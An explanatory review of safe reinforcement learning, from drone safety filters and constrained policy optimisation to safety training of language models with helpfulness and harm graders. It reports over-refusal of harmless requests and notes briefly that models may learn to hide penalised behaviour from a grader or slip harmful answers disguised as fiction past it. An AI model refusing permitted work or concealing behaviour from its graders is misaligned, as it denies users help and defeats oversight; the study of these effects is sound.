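Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a filter that plans further ahead, simulating a drone's next 20 control steps with a model of its motion. The filter accepts an action if the drone can still reach a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows this.

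Adding such a filter after training can make a drone fly badly, because the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct, which causes jerky movement. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore used the filter during training, started episodes only from states that it could keep safe, and penalised corrections:

r′ = r − α × (size of the correction)²

This reintroduces a penalty, with a weight α to tune. In principle, it harms task performance less than the penalty in r − λc, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself, which produces the same flight and the same task reward. The best behaviour therefore need not change, however large α is.

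The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. The baseline for comparison was ordinary training that subtracted a penalty β for each violation. The table gives task returns, excluding penalties, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
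| Ordinary, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Between α = 0.1 and α = 10, the return with the filter changed by less than 2%. Ordinary training did best at β = 0.1 and failed to converge when β was above 1. The two weights multiply different quantities, so their ranges aren't directly comparable, but α seems easier to choose. The lower return at α = 100 may come from random exploration. A policy that flies close to a limit will sometimes propose an unsafe action by chance, so a heavy penalty trains it to stay farther from the limit.

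The weight α mainly affected how much the policy relied on the filter. At α = 0.1 and α = 1, removing the filter after training ruined the drone's performance, while at α = 10 the average return stayed the same. Every policy still broke limits without the filter, and none did with it.

The best filtered policy earned only 2% more than the best ordinary one when both flew with the filter, a small difference given standard deviations of about 14 points. The filter helped most clearly during training, when it prevented almost all violations. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed limits slightly when it could not satisfy them all. Each training step took about five times as long as without the filter, but the agent needed fewer steps.

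In a further experiment with a real drone, the model's largest prediction error was 0.127. Because there were many outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052. The smaller bound made the filter less restrictive, but a safety guarantee does not hold when the model's error exceeds the assumed bound.

### Restricting each policy update

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried two methods that don't need a full model of the drone, Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and neither converged. CPO comes from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). It leaves individual actions alone and solves a small constrained problem at each policy update:

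maximise the new policy's estimated return

subject to estimated cost ≤ d and KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. The policies within a distance δ of the current one form the trust region. The update must stay in this region because the return and cost estimates use data from the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates match the true return and cost in value and slope at the current policy but can be wrong further away. *TRC* (2023) describes how CPO approximates the return and cost with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic one to solve the problem quickly.

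In the earlier example of a gradually changing policy, the robot took Fast on a share p of its trips and Careful on the rest, with a cost of 0.05 + 0.15p. If the trust region lets p change by at most 0.1 per update, CPO raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.3, then to one third, where the cost reaches the limit of 0.10 and p stays constant. The ordinary adaptive weight made p swing between about 0 and two thirds on the same problem, so the method caused the swings rather than the task.

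This calculation assumes that the collision rate is measured exactly. If a noisy batch gives an estimate of 0.13 collisions per delivery when the true rate is 0.10, CPO lowers p by 0.1 even though the policy already meets the limit.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit, but bounds of this kind can be very loose. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive one for a related method. Even if the estimated cost meets the limit, it allows a true excess of

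√(2δ) × γA/(1 − γ)²

where A is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO recovers by lowering the cost as fast as it can, ignoring the reward. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this leaves the agent stuck when the limit is zero. In the yard-crossing example, the robot would recover by no longer trying to cross. Unless its skill were perfect, trying again would raise the expected number of failures above zero, so CPO would not allow it. The robot would become over-cautious even though its reward contains no penalty.

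### When the reward and cost gradients conflict

An update that improves the return may also raise the cost, depending on the angle between g_r, the direction that raises return fastest, and g_c, the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, a small step along either direction makes the other objective worse.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle such conflicts by removing from each direction the part that opposes the other. For return, the formula is

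g_r⁺ = g_r − [(g_r · g_c)/|g_c|²] g_c

and the formula for cost swaps the labels. The method then averages the two results. Suppose g_r is (4, 0) and g_c is (−1, 1). Their plain average, (1.5, 0.5), raises the return but also raises the cost. The corrected directions are (2, 2) and (0, 1), and their average, (1, 1.5), improves both.

The method works only if some direction improves both return and cost. When the robot's only choice is the share of Fast trips, g_r and g_c point in exactly opposite directions, so both corrected directions are zero and the policy doesn't move. The same happens wherever small changes can't raise return without raising cost. The method can therefore avoid wasteful updates on the way to the return-cost frontier, but it can't remove the trade-off there.

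Gu and colleagues combine the two directions only when the cost is within a band around the limit. The algorithm only lowers cost above the band and only raises return below it. In one experiment, the band extended 20 units on either side of the limit. The cost settled at the edge of a fixed band, but reached the limit when the band gradually shrank to zero. On two simulated robots, their method had higher returns and lower costs than CRPO, an earlier method that switches completely between the two objectives. In both comparisons, however, the algorithm ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, which would be risky on a real robot.

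Safety limits can also conflict or overlap. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. If staying in lane and avoiding collisions require nearly the same change, adding their gradients counts that change twice and makes the car too cautious. Their method drops gradients that nearly duplicate or oppose one already selected, then picks one of the rest at random. In one task with PPO, this raised the return from 137 to 221. The highest cost, as a multiple of its limit, rose from 0.61 to 1.04, so much of the gain probably came from using allowance the standard method had left unused.

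### Aiming for zero violations

Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for tasks where no violation is acceptable. At each update, the algorithm calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The update must achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in their main experiments, and within that limit the algorithm tries to raise the return.

Suppose the safest step would cut the cost by 2, and the step with the highest return would raise it by 1. The algorithm must then cut the cost by 1.5, which is 75% of the safest step's cut, so it combines five sixths of the safest step with one sixth of the other (⅚ × 2 − ⅙ × 1 = 1.5). Requiring the full cut of 2 would give CPO.

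They tested the method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, using the hardest version of the navigation tasks and a cost limit of zero for every baseline. The table shows the average return, average cost and share of episodes without a violation for five of the tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | 3.2 / 76 / 18% | −0.72 / 15 / 62% | −3.2 / 5.8 / 76% | 1.9 / 15 / 47% |
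| Point Goal | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 0.11 / 17 / 79% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 2.4 / 18 / 68% |
| Car Push | −0.20 / 34 / 65% | −0.21 / 6.3 / 89% | −1.4 / 4.2 / 93% | 0.53 / 14 / 71% |
| Car Circle | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | 13 / 18 / 81% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% |
| Hopper | 890 / 2.9 / 58% | 160 / 2.1 / 60% | 880 / 0 / 100% | 860 / 0.0003 / 100% |

The Lagrangian methods often either broke the safety rule or failed at the task. PPO-Lagrangian pressed some buttons but had a violation in 82% of episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian was safer but had a negative return. CPO was usually safer still but did even worse at the navigation tasks. In the goal task, a negative return means the robot tended to move away from its goal. On the Hopper, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, so a zero limit doesn't always prevent it from learning the task.

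A limit of zero is particularly hard on Lagrangian methods because their penalty weight can then rise but never fall. Kanwar and colleagues also did not retune the baselines' default settings for that limit. The results are therefore weak evidence about Lagrangian methods with a positive limit.

SB-TRPO fell short of its aim on the harder tasks, as more than half of its Point Button episodes had a violation. The required fraction also acts much like a penalty weight, since changing it between 60% and 90% on two tasks traded return for safety along a nearly straight line. But it seems easier to set than λ, because 75% worked reasonably well on all eight tasks.

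SB-TRPO's results depended heavily on how it estimated costs. It normally uses the costs recorded in complete episodes. When Kanwar and colleagues added critics for reward and cost, the return on Point Button rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the cost from 15 to 36. They suggest that the reward critic was fairly accurate but the cost critic learned little from rare violations, so the updates favoured risky behaviour.

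### Combining a penalty with a trust region

Sun and colleagues reintroduce the penalty in FCPO, which keeps CPO's trust region but replaces the strict cost limit in each update with a hinge penalty of slope σ. Every update then has a solution, even if the current policy's cost is far above the limit, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. As with the hinge for the delivery robot, any σ above the largest Lagrange multiplier should leave the constrained solution unchanged.

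The experiments fit this prediction. Sun and colleagues tried σ at 5, 10, 20 and 40 on eight tasks, and the return changed by less than 10% on each. However, the algorithm also adjusts a set of multipliers within each update. These can compensate for different values of σ, which may partly explain why the return changed so little.

With a cost limit of 25, FCPO had the highest return in all eight tasks and met the limit in six. On Swimmer, its return was 147 at a cost of 19, while CPO's was 39 at a cost of 27. FCPO exceeded the limit in the two goal tasks, with average costs of about 30 and 31. P3O, which uses a similar penalty but lacks FCPO's trust region and its procedure for adjusting multipliers, had almost no return in those tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the size of the penalty is hard to tune without these two additions, but the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributes.

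These results come from a policy trained with one seed and tested with ten other seeds, so they don't show how much training runs vary. During testing, the robot always took its policy's preferred action instead of exploring. This raised the return in one circling task from about 47 to 96. The tested policy was therefore quite different from the randomised policy whose cost the algorithm had controlled.

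### Losses from the task and from the method

Some loss of return is unavoidable when a task conflicts with its safety limits. The drone's position limits were 5% smaller than the figure-eight it had to fly, so no safe policy could follow the figure exactly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter adds no lasting loss beyond this if it is permissive enough, because the best policy under the filter has the same long-run return as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations during training. Their final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents, which must have missed a better policy whenever they earned less.

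Much of the remaining loss comes from how the agent learns. The spaceship could reach its target safely, but the agent trained with a penalty never learned to. CPO's negative returns show that removing the penalty isn't always enough. An agent without a model still has to discover which actions are dangerous, and a strict limit can stop it from gathering the experience it needs.

CPO, SB-TRPO and FCPO learn about danger from violations during training, so they need enough violations to estimate the safety cost reliably. If accidents are very rare, almost every batch contains none, and the policy looks perfectly safe. A filter like the drone's must be given a model, a bound on the model's errors and a safe fallback in advance. Hovering may be a suitable fallback for a drone, but it is harder to find one for a car in fast traffic, which can't simply stop.

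Filters also work better for rules that must hold at every step than for limits on an average. An owner who accepts an average of 0.10 collisions per delivery still needs a method that limits the expected number of collisions.

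## Penalising harmful answers when training language models

Training a language model to avoid harmful answers has the same structure as the delivery robot problem, except in how harm is measured. A simulator can count the robot's collisions exactly, but a person or another model has to read each answer and judge whether it is harmful, and some of those judgements are wrong.

### From collisions to harmful answers

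The policy is the language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the state is the user's request plus the text so far, and an episode is one complete answer. The task reward is a score for helpfulness and the cost is a score for harmfulness. Both usually arrive only when the answer is finished. Training normally also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which makes it harder for the model to exploit quirks in the scores.

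A language model that refuses every request is like the robot that never leaves its bay. Over-refusal is a milder and more common problem, in which a model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. An instruction alone can cause it. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) told a small model to decline harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell from 17.1% to 5.0%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to look risky rose from 3% to 25%.

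Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable, because a user who wants instructions for a crime will find a safe answer less useful. Harmless requests involve no such conflict, so over-refusal happens when the model or the grader fails to distinguish them from harmful ones.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, they have to decide for themselves how much harm to accept in a helpful answer.

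In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm, then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another in 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, against 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one.

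The researchers' original constraint required every answer to be safe. Because this is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, they instead limited the average cost, using a penalty weight that adjusts during training. In the first round the limit was zero, so two safe answers with a cost of −3 each could offset a harmful one with a cost of +6. Limiting the average cost therefore does not cap the share of harmful answers.

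They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges' ratings correspond to preferring the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was evidently far from the return-cost frontier, so helpfulness and harmlessness could improve at once. The adaptive weight explains only part of the improvement, because each round also brought new preference data, and the last two added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model.

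In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed weight times the cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but both improved the model less than the adaptive weight did.

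This is decent evidence that the adaptive rule saves searching for a good weight, and weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it. Only two of the seven weights tested were in the useful range, and a value such as 1.5 or 3 might have done better. The designers also still did some tuning themselves. Between the first and second rounds, they tightened the limit from 0 to −3, halved the starting weight and quadrupled the speed at which the weight changed.

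Later methods keep the separate scores but use them differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the adaptive weight to models that read images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) is critical of the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO avoids reinforcement learning by turning the constrained problem into supervised learning, and HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

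### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can have harmless or harmful purposes. OpenAI's post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration or building explosives.

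Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One grader scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety s from 0 (a severe violation of the safety policy) to 1 (full compliance). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative.

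The table uses invented scores to compare this product with an ordinary penalty, h − λ(1 − s), for two requests. For the first request, the model can either give dangerous instructions or decline and offer alternatives. For the second, it can give either a slightly risky overview or a bare refusal.

| Answer | h | s | Product | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
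| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slightly risky overview | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5, the dangerous instructions score higher in the first comparison, and with λ = 3, the bare refusal scores higher in the second. The product is higher for the refusal with alternatives and the overview, and it has no weight to tune. A penalty with λ between 0.6 and about 2.7 would give the same results, but a designer would have to find that range.

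The product also equals h − h(1 − s), which is the helpfulness score minus a safety penalty weighted by that same score. The penalty can therefore reduce an unsafe answer's reward to zero but not below it. Dangerous instructions and a bare refusal both score zero, so the reward alone does not favour the refusal. Credit for indirect help solves this because a good refusal then scores above zero.

The same ceiling affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a full answer has h = 1, the model can't tell whether the grader will give it s = 1 or s = 0 (a severe violation), and a refusal is worth 0.4. Under the product, the full answer has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a severe violation exceeds 60%. With the penalty at λ = 3, the threshold is 20%. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but a product sets no limit on how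 often violations happen. In practice the model may seldom be so unsure, because it first learns from worked examples to reason about the safety policy before answering.

They tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, slightly less safe on malicious ones, and about equally safe on the rest. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which, much like the training reward, gives a bare refusal 1 point and concrete alternatives 3.

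Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The second pair in the table are released models, which also differ in many other ways.

| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, new method | Refusal-trained answer more helpful | New method's answer more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
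| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support judging answers instead of requests. They provide little evidence about whether multiplying the scores is better than subtracting a penalty, because the baseline was refusal training and the new method also changed the worked examples. At least one later method still separates requests to answer from requests to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusals but steers the model towards explaining them and offering constructive alternatives.

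### What a wrong grade teaches

A penalty applies only when the grader flags an answer as harmful. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for helpfulness, a refusal earns 0, and a flagged answer loses λ points. If the grader flags a share f of the answers to some kind of request, answering earns 1 − λf points on average, so it scores higher than refusing only if f is below 1/λ.

With λ = 10, the model does best to refuse any kind of request for which the grader flags more than 10% of answers. If the grader wrongly flags 12% of harmless answers about medicines, the model does best to refuse questions about medicines. If it catches only 5% of harmful answers disguised as fiction, the model does best to write them. Raising λ to 100 lowers the threshold to 1%, which would deter the disguised answers, but the model would then learn to refuse harmless requests even if the grader wrongly flagged only 2%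 of the answers. The penalty can make the model refuse one kind of request and answer the other only if 1/λ lies between their flag rates, so no weight helps if the grader flags both equally often. Models may also learn to hide penalised behaviour from the grader.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model flags too many safe answers as unsafe. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer advises calling a locksmith, but the model gave it a cost of 0.80, which counted as unsafe. They attribute such errors to the model's sensitivity to keywords and its training on rankings. When annotators rank two safe answers, the model is trained to score one as more harmful, which can lead it to classify that answer as unsafe. Five answers to one prompt give ten such comparisons but only five safety labels, so the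 rankings can outweigh the labels.

Their own grader learns only from labels of safe and unsafe. They trained it on Safe RLHF's data and tested it on 1,000 of its examples. It wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe answers as unsafe and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. In the same test, Safe RLHF's cost model missed no unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 422 safe ones.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It implies an accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for the cost models in their three rounds. A misplaced cut-off would also produce this pattern of catching every unsafe answer while flagging almost every safe one. And the model that Safe RLHF trained answered most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal that contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones. By human judgement, it responded correctly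 to 221 of the harmless prompts and 179 of the harmful ones, compared with 225 and 191 for the newer model.

The two teams also disagree about rankings. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The classifiers and training data differed, so neither result shows which kind of grader is better in general.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

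Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adaptive weight with a fixed hinge, which penalises the model only when its average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a weight of R_max/ε keeps the excess below ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice that. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, and it applies only to the cost model's score, not to harm that the cost model misses.

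Their experiment on the size of the weight shows the familiar trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, the grader still scored many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, as unsafe. With the weight fixed at 30, it scored all answers as safe, but many became much less helpful. Once a hinge penalty is steep enough, making it steeper shouldn't change the best policy, so the loss of helpfulness at 30 probably arose during training.

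A further experiment separated the effect of the grader from that of the penalty. Human evaluators judged the answers of four models.

| Grader | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive weight | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive weight | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new grader alone raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points, and the hinge alone raised it by 6. Together they raised it by 30. It isn't clear why the combination did so much better. The prompts came from the team's own collection, which may favour the team's grader.

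Two other comparisons differ on how much the new model improves on Safe RLHF. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new model's answers were graded safe, against 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the same grader had been used to train the new model. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, the new one won 59% of the harmlessness comparisons and 54% of the helpfulness comparisons, with ties counted as half. The human comparisons show a much smaller advantage and are probably more trustworthy.

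### Limits enforced by a biased grader

Han studied how grading errors affect an adaptive weight, using a two-billion-parameter model that could read images. The model had to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones, and each limit had its own weight. Another open model graded the answers by estimating the probability that an answer was harmful or was a refusal.

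A grader can rank answers well and still get the average wrong. If the limit on harm is 10%, an adaptive weight that settles will hold the true rate at 6% when the grader overstates it by 4 percentage points, and at 14% when the grader understates it by the same amount. With a larger error, the weight may never settle. Han's grader put the average probability of refusal on harmless requests at 18%, when the labelled rate was 2%. The model appeared to be over the 10% limit on refusals throughout, so the weight on refusals kept rising, which pushed the model to refuse less and made it less safe.

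Han corrected the grader's averages using a few hundred labelled training answers. The table shows averages over three runs, with harm measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 harmless requests that look risky.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected grader | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected grader | 4.8% | 4.0% |

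The correction reduced harm in every run. It also roughly tripled over-refusal compared with training without limits, but the original rate was very low and the set of requests was small. The same model labelled the data for the correction and judged the final answers, which could have made the result look better than it was. However, labels from a different model worked almost as well in a related set of runs. The judge caught an estimated 72% of harmful answers, based on a person's check of 200 answers.

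To test false alarms and misses separately, Han distorted another grader's probabilities without changing their order. Cubing them turns 0.2 into 0.008, which makes harm look rare. Both weights then fell to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, no better than without limits. Raising the probabilities to the power of 0.3 turns 0.2 into 0.62. Both weights then rose to their cap of 10, and 7.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted grader. Over-refusal was 5% in the one run reported, up from 3%. It may have stayed low because the distortion also exaggerated refusals, so the two penalties worked against each other.

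Fixed weights were hard to choose here too. With the second grader, the adaptive weight on harm peaked at 2 and ended at 1.42, and the model gave 7.6% harmful answers. A weight fixed at 2 gave 8.1%, but one fixed at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no penalty. The final value of an adaptive weight may therefore be a poor choice for a fixed one. But each fixed weight had only one run, and results varied considerably between runs. The weight also did not carry over between graders. With the first grader, a weight of 2 gave 9.7% harmful answers, compared with 7.1% for the corrected limits.

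### A weight that cancels out

Even a correct grade and a large weight may have no effect if the training algorithm rescales the reward afterwards. GRPO, the algorithm Han used, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

On a harmful prompt, Han's task reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. Subtracting a penalty of λp gives

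r = 1 − (1 + λ)p

Suppose two answers have p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Without a penalty, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. With λ = 4, the rewards are 0 and −2, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty leaves the rescaled rewards at +1 and −1.

The experiments matched this calculation. Even with the corrected grader, the weight on harm, λ, rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 in three runs, but 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% without limits. Leaving out the division solved the problem, as did rescaling the task reward and the penalty separately before combining them. A designer who didn't know this might see λ rise without any change in behaviour and conclude that the task needed an even larger penalty.

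### Lower scores on harmless tasks

Safety training can also weaken abilities unrelated to harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) studies models that are trained to reason step by step and then given safety training. The reasoning training made the models less safe. Safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning ability, a loss the paper calls the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures this tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training.

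A safety limit rarely rules out the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so the return-cost frontier can't explain most of this loss. A likelier cause is interference between two abilities that share parameters. The proposed remedies fit that explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also reports earlier findings that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, selects training problems of moderate difficulty, and uses several automatically checkable rewards to improve safety while preserving general ability.

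Supervised training on example answers can also cause the tax. Testing only for harmful answers and over-refusal can therefore miss some of the loss in performance. Han also ran a general test of questions about images, where scores stayed at about 78% to 81%, close to the original model's 79%.
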